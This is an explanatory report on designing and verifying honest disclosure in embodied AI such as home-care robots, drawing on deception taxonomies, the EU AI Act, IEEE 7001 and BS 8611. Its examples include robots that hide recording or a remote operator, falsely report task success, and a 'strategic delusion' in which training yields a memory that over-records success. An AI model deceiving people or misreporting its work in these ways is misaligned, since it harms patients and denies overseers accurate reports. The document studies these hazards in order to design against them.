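# Specifying and verifying honest disclosure in robots and other embodied AI systems at the design stage

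## What honest disclosure means for a machine with a body

An embodied AI system, such as a robot or a self-driving car, is one that senses and acts in the physical world through a body. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe these systems as the overlap between classical robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and software agents, which plan and decide but have no bodies. Such machines already deliver packages, guard public spaces and look after people in elder-care homes. People who share a room with one need to know certain things about it, and the machine is often their only source.

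Disclosure means any speech, text, light, sound or movement by which the system informs a person about itself. Lawmakers have begun to require some disclosures, ethicists argue about which robot signals deceive, and engineers have to implement the resulting requirements in hardware and code. They must do this early, because what a maker can show about a robot before selling it depends heavily on how the maker built it.

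Take a home-care robot. It fetches medicine from a kitchen cupboard and carries it to a patient's bedside. It has a camera and a voice, and when a job defeats it, a human operator somewhere else can connect and drive it. After each trip it reports whether the delivery is done. Such a robot may have to disclose four facts:

- it is a machine;
- its camera is recording;
- a remote operator is driving it;
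- the delivery succeeded, or it failed.

The example is close to what companies already sell. At the end of October 2025 the American firm 1X opened pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. According to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania, an owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset steers NEO through any chore it cannot yet do alone. In one early press trial, a person with such a headset controlled every movement, including a trip of more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge. During a session the employee sees and hears what the robot's sensors pick up, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The owner has to schedule the session and let the operator in. That safeguard is weaker in a care setting, where the owner may be a daughter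 in another city and the person in front of the camera her father.

### The body as a set of signals

A chatbot communicates in words, but people also read a robot's face, posture and movement. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from social robotics. A customer-service robot smiles to signal that people may approach it. A robot that clears restaurant tables hesitates before it lifts a plate, which gives the diner time to react. Another holds a person's gaze, which makes the person feel attended to, though the software is only tracking a face. A realistic voice encourages people to credit the machine with human characteristics, so a half-asleep patient who hears one from the hallway could take it for a visiting nurse. Robots can also signal with lights. Smartmania reports that the glowing rings where NEO's ears would be change colour for as long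 as an operator is connected.

The same physical signal can inform or mislead. A pause before lifting the plate suggests that the robot will stop if the diner objects, which is misleading if it will lift the plate regardless. Closed eyelids suggest that a robot has stopped watching, but, as Berzuk and colleagues note, it can go on observing through cameras mounted elsewhere. Channels can also contradict one another, which a designer who checks only the robot's speech will miss. If the care robot announces that it is recording and then shuts its eyes, the patient has two signals and no rule for choosing between them.

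Bodies also make the signals stronger. In the studies that Berzuk and colleagues review, participants gave a physically present robot more personal space than an on-screen agent, complied more readily with its requests, and felt more sympathy for it when it seemed distressed. Even a live video feed of a robot drew weaker emotional responses than a robot in the room. The reviewers suspect an evolved readiness to detect living things, though they acknowledge that nobody understands the mechanism well, and that many demonstrations of robots manipulating people rely on staged, exaggerated behaviour. They worry that people may be unable to act on what they know. People react before they reason, so a line in the manual explaining that the robot has no feelings may not be enough to counter the reaction.

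### Honesty, truthfulness and completeness

The everyday demand that a robot "be honest" combines three standards, and a robot can fail any one while meeting the other two. An honest robot asserts only what its internal state represents as true, and does not act so as to create false beliefs. A truthful robot asserts only what is true, whatever its internal state represents. A robot's disclosure is complete when it includes everything the person needs to know.

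Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, write honesty (in the narrower sense that covers statements alone) and truthfulness as logical implications over every statement S, together with a further property that they name "undeluded":

$$\text{Honest}:\ \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

$$\text{Undeluded}:\ \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is true}(S))$$

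$$\text{Truthful}:\ \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{is true}(S))$$

A robot is honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if it believes only what is true. A robot that is both is truthful, meaning that it states only what is true. If an honest robot states a falsehood, then one of its beliefs is wrong. A "belief" here is information that the robot's decision layer, the part of the software that chooses goals and actions, has recorded in memory and uses in its choices. The term implies nothing about consciousness.

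Suppose the robot puts the pill box down, the box slides off behind the bed, and a reflection on the tabletop leads the vision software to record "box on table". The robot then reports a completed delivery. The report matches the robot's memory and withholds nothing, so it fails only on truthfulness.

Now suppose a faulty gripper sensor registers a drop halfway down the hall, and the robot's memory records a failed delivery even though the box reaches the table. To spare patients worry, a programmer has made the speech software announce success at the end of every trip. The announcement happens to be true, but it is dishonest because it contradicts the robot's own record.

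Suppose a robot brings a patient medicine and correctly says so, but gives no sign that its camera recorded the bedroom throughout. It also makes no gesture to suggest that the camera is off. Everything the robot asserted was true and matched its memory, but its disclosure was incomplete because the patient still does not know about the recording.

A machine that never asserts anything satisfies the formulas for honesty and truthfulness, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. They propose, in terms borrowed from logic, that developers raise both the probability that whatever the system states is true (soundness) and the probability that it would state any given truth if someone asked (completeness). Answering when asked is not enough for a care robot, because a patient who doesn't know that an operator can connect will never ask about it. Disclosing everything wouldn't help either, since patients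 don't want reports on motor temperatures. Designers can instead work with a list of disclosure requirements, each a testable statement of what the robot must disclose, to whom, when and in what form.

Evans and colleagues think honesty alone is a poor public standard, partly because of a loophole they call strategic delusion. If training rewards the care robot both for reporting success and for making reports that match its memory, the easiest way to earn both rewards is a memory that records success too readily. The robot then reports honestly what it remembers but is often wrong. A developer can unintentionally produce the same effect by defining "delivered" loosely, as "the gripper opened somewhere near the table".

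### Danaher's three kinds of robotic deception

In *Robot Betrayal*, John Danaher of NUI Galway sets three conditions for robotic deception. The robot must use a verbal or bodily signal, this use must violate the expectations people normally attach to such a signal, and the violation must serve an ulterior end, either the robot's or a third party's. The robot that misread the tabletop meets the first two conditions but not the third, because its mistake serves nobody, so on this account its error is not deception.

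Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus instead on the person deceived. They argue that false beliefs can arise without anyone intending them, and that deception in social robotics is wrong when it has harmful effects. This approach is better for design work. A patient who skips a dose because of a false report suffers the same harm whatever the motive behind it, and an engineer can look for features that could mislead without first proving that somebody wanted them to. A deceptive hazard is a feature or behaviour that could lead a person to a false belief and so to harm. Danaher's condition about ulterior ends matters more afterwards, when someone has to decide whom to blame.

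His classification is useful on either view. He sorts deceptive signals by their content:

- *External state deception* misrepresents the world outside the robot.
- *Superficial state deception* suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks.
- *Hidden state deception* conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot has. Danaher's main example is a robot that averts its eyes while a concealed camera goes on recording.

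Of the care robot's four facts, the delivery is an external matter because it concerns whether the box is on the bedside table. The camera is a matter of hidden state. Being a machine falls mostly under superficial state, because the robot's human-sounding voice suggests a person's understanding and concern where there may be none.

Concealing a remote operator fits two of the categories. It hides a capacity the robot has, which is to let a stranger see and handle things in the bedroom, and it lets onlookers credit the robot with a skill it lacks. In October 2024 Tesla showed its Optimus robots pouring drinks and chatting with guests at a company event. According to Smartmania, people working remotely controlled part of this, and Elon Musk did not mention it on stage. An operator also complicates what looked like the simplest disclosure, "I am a machine", which is at best half true while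 a person is talking through the loudspeaker.

For cases like this, Danaher proposes asking whose motives the robot's signals really serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano woos Roxane through letters she believes are from the more handsome Christian. The parallel is nearly literal when a person operates the robot remotely, and the signals can serve more than one party. A NEO session, for example, gets the owner's chore done and also gives 1X data to train the robot.

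Danaher judges some of the three kinds more harshly than others. He regards hidden state deception as a form of betrayal that calls for special protections, but he thinks superficial state deception is mostly not deception. His reason is ethical behaviourism, his name for the view that outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states, including another human's. On this view, a robot that behaves completely and consistently as if it cared gives people sufficient warrant to respond as if it did. The view concerns evidence and leaves open what inner states, if any, the robot has. It also does not justify relying on every cue. Painted eyes do not show that a robot can see, so a person should check whether it can describe the room. Berzuk and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that social robots are fundamentally deceptive because they present a thin façade in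 place of states they do not have.

The dispute is about whether there is a checkable fact behind the signal. That is hard to settle for affection, but a technician can easily check the four facts: that the thing is a machine, that the camera is storing video, that someone is connected, and that the box is on the table. So a designer can require the robot to correct a patient who mistakes it for a nurse without first settling whether robots have feelings. How seriously the public takes each kind of signal is a separate question, which researchers have studied in surveys.

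### Where a false statement can start

A simple robot program has four parts, and a false report of a delivery can start in any of them.

| Part | What it does | How a false "delivery done" can start there |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns camera images and other sensor readings into facts such as "box on table" | It classifies a folded tissue as the pill box |
| Decision layer | Stores those facts and chooses goals and actions | It marks the job as done when the last step ends, without a look at the table |
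| Motor control | Turns chosen actions into movements of wheels and arm, and returns a status | It returns "box released" although the box has stuck to a finger |
| Speech | Turns stored facts into words | It renders "gripper opened" as "your medicine is on the table" |

Lights and facial displays sit beside speech and can go wrong in the same way.

The location of the fault determines which standard the robot fails. Faults in perception and motor control put a wrong fact into memory, which the robot then reports honestly. A decision layer that never checks the table does the same, but because of a carelessly written rule rather than a bad reading. Only the speech fault makes the robot say something that differs from its memory, so it is the only failure of honesty among these faults. If a team repairs only the speech software, the robot will be honest but will still announce deliveries that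 did not happen.

Dividing a robot's software into separate parts creates a further problem, because the robot can give a false answer without any part contradicting its own record. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who tells the public something she believes but her colleagues know to be false. She has not lied, but the company arguably has. Similarly, a robot's networking software may register that an operator has connected, but the speech software never receives the message. When the patient asks, the robot replies that it is working on its own. The sensible response is to judge the robot as a whole and to design it so that each fact on the disclosure list reaches every channel that might communicate it.

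A true statement can also become false after a robot makes it. "The camera is off" may be true at two o'clock and false at five past, when an operator connects and switches the camera on. Unlike a spoken statement, a light can change with the state it indicates.

### When nobody can say what the system takes to be true

All this assumes that the robot has a memory in which an engineer can look up "box on table". Many newer robots have no such memory. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Perlo and colleagues explain that it treats control as predicting the next token, or small unit of data, in a sequence that mixes images and language. Such a network can misidentify an object in view and then generate a plausible but unsafe plan around it. It is hard to say whether the network "believed" that the tissue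 was a pill box, because any information it held about the object is spread across many unlabelled numbers.

The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, distinguishes dishonesty, which is asserting something the model assesses as false, from incompetence, which is asserting a falsehood that the model assesses as true. Researchers can sometimes tell the two apart by working out from a model's internals what it assesses as true. When they have no insight into what the model assesses as true, if it assesses anything, honesty is "operationally undefined", meaning that no procedure would settle whether the system was honest. The document mainly concerns general-purpose AI, but it explicitly includes models that output robotic actions.

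Nobody can therefore check a maker's claim that a robot built on such a network is honest. Evans and colleagues saw that this could encourage a developer who wanted a system that could lie without penalty to build one that nobody can interpret. As one remedy, they discuss certifying only designs whose honesty is relatively easy to establish. They concede that this would cost money and limit which models are allowed, and that some developers might stay away as a result.

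Testers can still check whether the robot's signals are true. They can look for the box at the bedside, compare the recording light with the stored video, or compare the operator light with the connection log. But outside checks can't easily show whether the robot's signals will be true next time. A robot that announces success after every trip, regardless of the outcome, will appear truthful until its first failed delivery.

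### Verification, validation and early choices

A maker has to show both that a system meets its stated requirements, which engineers call verification, and that those requirements are the right ones for the people affected, which they call validation. The *Singapore Consensus* summarizes the two as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?"

Suppose the care robot's ear lights must turn orange within one second of an operator connecting and stay orange while the operator is connected. An engineer can verify this with a stopwatch and a connection log. Validating it means finding out whether a patient with cataracts can see the orange and whether a visiting grandchild knows what it means. Smartmania writes that NEO's change of colour makes it clear at a glance that a human is controlling the robot, which is true for people who have learned what the colour means. A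 robot could pass every verification test on its lights and still leave the whole household uninformed. A requirement such as "the patient always knows when someone is watching" has the opposite problem. It states the right aim, but it describes the patient's state of mind, so a tester first has to translate it into signals the robot can produce and effects an experiment can measure.

Some design decisions limit the available evidence long before testing. If the robot has no sensor that can view the tabletop after the gripper opens, no later software update will give it grounds to report a delivery. The most it can truthfully say is that it let go of the box. If software alone switches the recording light, anyone relying on the light has to trust that software. If the robot keeps no record of what it had in memory when it spoke, nobody can later compare what it said with what it had in memory.

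How the software is divided matters most. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification, and it gives a complete guarantee under stated assumptions. The *Singapore Consensus* cautions that current methods cannot give such strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced models, but a guarantee can cover some modules of a system without covering the rest. A maker who keeps the decision to report "delivered" in a small, separate decision layer can therefore still hope to prove something about it, once someone has defined in logic what counts as a lie. A maker who trains a single network to go from camera images to spoken words has largely given up that option and will have to rely on tests. Even with a separate layer, the proof can establish that the robot never reports a delivery unless its memory records one, but it assumes that whatever perception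 wrote into the memory is correct.

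## What laws and transparency standards require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI system. The provider is whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, which for the home-care robot is the maker, not the family or the care company. The maker must meet this duty by the day the robot goes on sale. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the American law firm Jones Walker.

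The article is short and does not mention robots. On 20 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved the content of guidelines on how to read it. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until every translation was ready, and made the guidelines applicable only from then. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) now describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions. Jones Walker gives 12 November as the date of publication in the Official Journal. Makers therefore had to obey the article for about three months without any guidelines in force.

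The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. But the Commission wrote them partly for the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the article, so a maker who departs from the guidelines should be able to explain why.

### Which robots Article 50(1) covers

The guidelines in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) set four conditions. There must be an AI system, its provider must intend it to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with human beings. Interaction includes an exchange of actions as well as words, so a robot that silently holds out a pill box and waits for the patient to take it is interacting. The Commission lists humanoid robots, cobots (robots built to work alongside people) and robotic companion pets among the systems covered. It excludes traditional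 industrial robots that work in a closed setting and are not meant to interact with anyone, such as those that assemble electronics. The same mechanical arm could be covered or excluded, depending on whether its maker intends people to work with it.

The maker's duty to build in disclosure still applies when the robot is used in a private home, although a daughter who uses it to look after her father has none of the duties that the Act places on professional users. Calling a home trial "research" does little to change this, because the Act's exemption for testing before a product reaches the market does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A maker who tries the care robot in patients' flats before launch therefore has to build the disclosure first.

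The disclosure requirement has an exception for interactions that are obviously with an AI system. The European Commission says that visible mechanical parts make it more obvious that an interaction is artificial, and that close imitation of the natural equivalent makes it less obvious. A robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal therefore doesn't qualify. It must be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect member of the robot's likely audience, which includes bystanders as well as customers. The provider has to demonstrate that almost no doubt remains. The provider cannot use the exception if the audience includes elderly people or people with cognitive disabilities for whom the interaction is less obvious.

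That rules it out for the care robot, even if its motors are plainly visible. The Commission exempts AI built into home appliances if it only operates the appliance, but a machine that talks to a patient and brings medicine is unlikely to qualify.

The guidelines don't discuss a weakness in the mechanical-parts factor. A patient can see from exposed joints that the body is a machine, but not whether software or a person is controlling it. NEO's visible motors are the same in both cases. People can therefore learn much less from the mechanical appearance of a robot that can switch between the two than from that of a robotic dog.

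### What the robot has to disclose, and when

The robot must give the information clearly and accessibly, no later than the first interaction. The European Commission lets the provider choose the technique but considers some methods insufficient on their own. A distinctive tone can help, particularly for people with poor eyesight, but it is not enough alone, and neither is a sentence in the terms and conditions, a vague label such as "assistant", or a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs". A care robot that chimes when it enters the bedroom and has "home assistant" printed on its chest therefore does not meet the requirement. For systems with a voice, the Commission suggests an opening spoken statement such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". It also recommends coloured frames and icons to complement a text disclosure, so a maker would be unwise to rely on a light alone.

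One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier contexts, and several of its examples fit the care robot: elderly users, people with disabilities, health advice, and users who may become emotionally attached. It also warns against disclosures so frequent that people stop noticing them. A maker has to choose a reminder interval that is neither too long nor too short, and be able to defend it.

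Some disclosures depend on what the person says. The robot must identify itself when someone asks about its nature or the origin of the interaction, and when the exchange gives reason to think that the person is confused about dealing with an AI. Software can recognise "Are you a robot?" and its common variants fairly easily, but when a half-asleep patient says "Thank you, nurse", it has to infer a mistaken belief from a polite remark. A usable requirement might read: "If a person addresses the robot as a human being, the robot states in its next reply, aloud and in that person's language, that it is a machine run by AI." A tester can check that with a script of fifty remarks, some confused and some merely affectionate.

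The guidelines go further for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. A provider often can't predict whom an agent will meet. When it can't, the European Commission writes, the provider should design the agent "at the architecture level", and instruct it, to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. This probably applies to the care robot, because its maker planned for the patient, but a neighbour, a paramedic or a grandchild may also walk in.

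The guidelines do not specify a robot's architecture. One sensible reading is that self-identification belongs in a component that runs during every task and responds whenever the sensors detect an unfamiliar person. If it were part of the script for "deliver medicine", the robot would not identify itself during other tasks. In a robot with a separate decision layer, the maker can put the rule there, while the maker of a single end-to-end network has to train or prompt it to identify itself.

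Agents must also disclose whom they are acting for. Jones Walker regards this as a rule about accountability more than transparency, since it lets people know who is responsible for what the agent does. The rule also addresses Danaher's Cyrano question about whose motives a robot's signals serve, but only partly, because a robot that says "I work for your daughter" has not disclosed that the session also supplies the manufacturer with training data.

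Finally, agents should identify themselves to the person instructing them at key steps, including reporting. If the care robot counts as an agent, it should remind the patient that it is an AI when it reports a delivery, but this duty does not cover whether the medicine arrived.

### The four facts under Article 50(1)

Article 50(1) covers only one of the four facts that the care robot may have to disclose. The person must learn that they are interacting with an artificial system and not a human.

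**Recording** falls under other laws. The European Commission does not count passive data collection as interaction, so a camera that only watches would not trigger the article. The robot's speech and movements do trigger it, but the resulting duty is to disclose the AI, not the video recording. Data protection law separately requires companies to inform the people whose data they handle, and the guidelines do not change that. Consumer law forbids misleading omissions about a product's main characteristics and requires clear information about them before a sale. These consumer rules protect the buyer, so a daughter who orders the robot may know about its camera while her father, who spends his days in front of it, does not.

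Article 50(3) could add a duty to disclose if the robot's software reads the patient's emotions from his face. It requires deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system under their own authority, to inform the people exposed to emotion recognition. Under this article, a care company would have to tell the patient, but his daughter would not if she used the robot privately, because the Act excludes purely personal use from deployers' duties.

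A hidden **remote operator** is a person passing as software, whereas lawmakers wrote Article 50(1) mainly to prevent the reverse. Under the nearest guidance, which concerns services that mix AI output with human work, a provider must disclose AI-generated outputs unless humans have properly reviewed them and sent them as the main interlocutors. The possibility that a human could step in does not remove this duty. The maker of the care robot must therefore disclose the AI while the robot talks for itself, but has no duty under Article 50(1) while the operator talks through the loudspeaker. When control returns to the software, a spoken reminder would fit the Commission's advice to consider one after an interruption or a change in the system's role. The article does not require the robot to announce that an operator has connected. A duty to do so would have to come from data protection or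 consumer law, though the maker could also choose to tell the patient regardless.

Compliance can even create a false statement. The Commission suggests persistent labels as one way to keep people informed, but a permanent badge reading "You are interacting with an AI system" is false while a human operator is connected. Designers can fix this by using a display instead of a sticker and having the event that opens the operator's connection change both the display and the ear lights.

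Article 50(1) does not require the robot's report about **the delivery** to be true. Jones Walker point out that a label shows how a statement was made, but not whether it is correct or what to do if it is wrong. A robot that identified itself as an AI each time could falsely report every delivery and still comply with Article 50(1).

### The Machinery Regulation and planned actions

A second EU law adds something that was not among the four facts, namely what the robot is about to do. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from January 2027 and sets the health and safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. The relevant clause is in Annex III, among the principles of ergonomics. It concerns machines with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt such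 a machine to do two things:

- respond to people adequately and appropriately, for example in words or through gestures, facial expressions or body movement;
- communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible manner, for example what it is going to do and why.

So the care robot might say, "It's eight o'clock, so I'm going to the kitchen for your tablets." A hand-programmed robot that learns nothing arguably falls outside the clause, though patients have just as much reason to want to know where it is going.

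Machinery law defines "operators" narrowly, as the people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. A patient who sends the robot to the kitchen is probably an operator, but a grandchild standing in the hallway is not, even though the robot might bump into her. The 1X employee in a headset would presumably also be an operator, so the robot would have to disclose its plans to someone in another building but not to the child in front of it. Article 50(1) is broader because it covers everyone who interacts with the system.

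An engineer can confirm from a log that the robot spoke before it moved, but not that what it said was "comprehensible", as the clause requires. The clause also requires the robot to give a reason, but contains no procedure for checking that the software acted on that reason.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU regulation of July 2026, moved machinery to a different list in the AI Act. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI therefore no longer apply directly to machines, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

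For high-risk AI in machinery, the AI Act now applies only as far as its Article 2(2) provides. The wording of that provision determines whether the duty to disclose the AI still covers a robot whose AI is a safety component. However, fewer systems will count as safety components than before. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, limits safety functions to AI that its provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and excludes AI that serves solely for user assistance, automation or convenience. The care robot's collision avoidance would probably qualify, but its conversation probably would not. A maker can avoid the legal question by having the robot say in one sentence that it is an AI.

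### Grading transparency with IEEE 7001

Unlike either law, IEEE 7001-2021 offers a scale for how much a robot should explain, and to whom. The IEEE, an international engineering association, published it as a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. It belongs to a group of ethical standards for robots that began with BS 8611, a British guide to ethical design. Compliance is voluntary, as it is with standards generally. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, note that a standard becomes compulsory only where a regulation requires it, although a customer's contract can have much the same effect.

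*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard as a set of measurable, testable levels of transparency, defined separately for five groups of stakeholders: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A robot gets a level from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each group, with no overall mark. This is sensible because the recorded data an investigator needs would be useless to a patient wondering why the robot has stopped.

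In outline, the levels for users work like this in the care robot:

| Level | What users receive | What the care robot's maker might provide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A robot in a box |
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works and behaves in example situations | A large-print guide that covers deliveries, the camera and operator sessions |
| 2 | The same material as interactive training | A rehearsal in which the patient receives an empty pill box and sees an operator connect |
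| 3 | On request, a brief and immediate explanation of what the system has just done | "Why did you stop?" "There is a chair in the hallway." |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what the system would do in a given situation | "What would you do if I were asleep?" "Leave the box on your table and message your daughter." |
| 5 | A continuous explanation, adapted to the user's needs and circumstances | Short spoken updates for the patient, and a fuller account on a screen for a visiting nurse |

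Moving from level 2 to level 3 takes much more work. A maker can write a guide or design a rehearsal after finishing the robot. But to answer "Why did you stop?", the robot needs a record of what led to the stop and a way to turn it into words, and both are hard to add to finished software. Level 4 is harder still, because the robot has to work out its response to a situation that has not happened. A higher level isn't automatically better for the person either. A patient woken at night by a robot explaining its route to the charging station would prefer level 3.

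The standard therefore has the maker write a System Transparency Specification before anyone builds the robot, setting the level it should reach for each group. In a System Transparency Assessment, an assessor determines which levels an existing system has reached. Both use the same definitions, so the care company can write "level 3 for users" into its order and later check whether the robot it received meets that level.

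Suppose the maker specifies level 3. The engineers must then store the cause of each action and connect that store to the speech software. When the robot is finished, the assessor puts a chair in its way, asks why it stopped and gets a prompt answer. Then a remote operator connects and uses the robot to open a drawer. The assessor asks why, and the robot cannot answer because the operator made the decision. The maker must either add a reply such as "A remote operator opened it" or admit that level 3 holds only while the robot acts alone. The assessment revealed the hidden operator only because the assessor thought to ask. In a home, levels 3 and 4 also depend on the patient asking questions.

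### Provided, true and understood

In the definition that Winfield and Studley use, a certificate is an independent body's written assurance that a product meets specific requirements. The requirements in this section would mostly let such a body certify that a robot provides information. They call for an AI notice before the first interaction, an answer when someone asks the robot what it is, and an explanation within a reasonable time after a "why" question. An assessor can check all of this by testing the finished robot and timing its responses.

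Checking whether the information is true takes more work. A robot whose speech software answers every "Why did you stop?" with "Something was in my way" would pass if an assessor only blocked its path with a chair. A more thorough assessor would also cut the wireless connection, drain the battery and hide the pill box to see whether the explanation changes with the cause. This test is worthwhile, but it covers only a few of the many causes that will arise in a home.

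A correct notice does not show that anyone understood it. The European Commission wants providers to adapt notices so that vulnerable people fully understand them, but most of its concrete advice concerns wording, placement and timing. A maker could follow all of that advice and still have a patient who hears "AI-powered assistant" and thinks of a well-equipped human nurse, a misunderstanding that only a study with patients would reveal.

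Winfield and Studley also argued in 2023 that personal care robots in private homes faced no regulatory oversight, and that no agency was responsible for investigating accidents with them. Article 50(1) has since narrowed this gap in the EU, because the maker's duty still applies when the robot is used in a private home. But a market surveillance authority that enforces a rule about AI notices is not an accident investigator, and the rule gives it no reason to ask why a patient missed a dose.

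Partial disclosure may also do harm. Jones Walker cite research on misinformation warnings in which labelling some false content made the unlabelled content seem more credible. The effect may not carry over to robots, but if a robot in a patient's bedroom only sometimes announces that its camera is recording, the patient may take its silence to mean that the camera is off.

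## Finding the ways a robot could mislead people

Article 50(1) covers only one of the care robot's four facts, so the maker has to work out most of the disclosure requirements itself. Safety engineers face a similar problem and use hazard analysis to find the ways a machine could injure someone, ideally before anyone builds it. Researchers have adapted the method to find the ways a robot could mislead someone.

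In hazard analysis, a harm is damage and a hazard is something that could cause it. For the care robot, a false report of a delivery is a hazard, and the harm is a missed dose. Engineers estimate risk by combining the severity of the harm with its likelihood. Missing a dose of insulin is much more severe than missing a vitamin tablet, so the same false report carries a different risk for different patients. If the risk is too high, the team looks for a mitigation, such as having the robot look at the table before it reports success. The robot may still mistake a folded tissue for the pill box. Engineers call the risk that remains after mitigation the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable.

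### Ethical hazards in BS 8611

BS 8611, the British guide to ethical design, applies this procedure to harms other than injury. *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) describes it as almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The standard defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being, society or the environment, and an ethical hazard as anything that could cause such harm. The ethical risk depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard and how severe that exposure is. By this definition, a patient who is distressed to learn that a stranger watched him through the robot has suffered a harm, even if he never missed a pill.

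The 2016 edition lists 20 ethical hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal group includes deception and anthropomorphisation, the tendency to credit a machine with human qualities. The two overlap, but listing anthropomorphisation separately helps a team catch humanlike features that mislead people unintentionally. For chatbots, *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) attributes the ethical problem more to the false beliefs and misplaced trust that humanlike cues can encourage than to the cues themselves.

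For each risk, BS 8611 suggests mitigations and ways to verify or validate them. It is guidance for designers, not a code of practice.

A new edition replaced the 2016 text in March 2023. BSI, the British standards body, says in its summary, *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), that the revision updated Table 1, Clause 5 and Clause 7 to help users identify ethical risks. In the 2016 edition, Clause 5 covered ethical guidelines and measures, and Clause 7 covered verification and validation. The basic approach is the same, but the 2016 list of hazards may no longer be current. BSI also sells a tracked-changes version for comparing the two editions.

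### RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear

Winfield and Winkle tried out ethical risk assessment on RoboTed, a hypothetical smart teddy bear that recognises its owner's face, tells stories and sings. Its eyes are cameras, and a cloud-based chatbot generates its conversation. In its child-minder mode, parents can remotely watch, listen and speak through the bear, much as an operator can through the care robot.

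The two researchers worked through four categories of risk: physical, psychological, privacy and security, and environmental. For each hazard they described what could go wrong, rated its likelihood as high, medium or low, and proposed a mitigation. These are the psychological, privacy and security entries:

| Hazard | What could go wrong | Level | Proposed mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a "RoboTed needs to sleep now" function |
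| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Keep the chatbot from using language that suggests feelings |
| Over-trust by the child | She cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | Announce child-minder mode, and use the parents' own voices in it |
| Over-trust by the parents | They come to rely on the bear as a child minder | High | Remove the child-minder function |
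| Uncanny valley (unease at something almost lifelike) | The child is frightened of the bear | Low | Use a cartoon voice, and involve children in early trials |
| Weak security | Hackers take over the sensors and controls | High | Strong encryption and password protection |
| Privacy | Someone steals images or recordings of the child | Medium | Delete personal data immediately, in a way auditors can check |
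| Lack of transparency | Nobody can investigate an accident, because there are no logs | High | Build in a secure data logger |

A child who trusts the bear too much can make two mistakes. She may tell it a secret while her parents are listening. She may also, when nobody is listening, tell it something she wants them to know but is too embarrassed to say in person. The second mistake matters for the care robot too, because a patient who has fallen might call out to an operator who disconnected an hour ago.

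Some mitigations change the product substantially. Winfield and Winkle consider the risk from parents relying on the child-minder function so serious that they suggest removing the function. A maker who looked only for better wording or a brighter light would miss this option.

The assessment has gaps, however. The tables give likelihood but not severity, and the researchers did not rate the risks again after mitigation, so the residual risk is unknown. A child who hears her father's voice from a teddy bear might think the bear is imitating him. Winfield and Winkle acknowledge the process is subjective and that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trust. They also found several hazards that BS 8611 does not include, such as the lack of data logs.

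A team can use prompts to look for hazards beyond those on a standard list. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024), in *EHAZOP*, adapted a technique in which participants apply guidewords such as "more", "late", "opposite" and "never" to each of a robot's functions and ask what would happen if the function departed from the user's expectations in that way. In a trial with Ari, a humanoid assistive robot, they examined its monitoring of the user's face for signs of loneliness. One hazard they recorded was that the user believes Ari is monitoring them when it is not. This can mislead a user as badly as a camera that is secretly on, because a patient who thinks the robot is watching over him may not wear his alarm pendant.

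### Losses, hazards and control

Guidewords direct attention to one function at a time, but some problems arise from the way the parts of a system interact. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. A real aircraft pitches down slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software did not reproduce this movement, so pilots lacked a signal that they were stopping and pressed the brakes harder and longer than needed.

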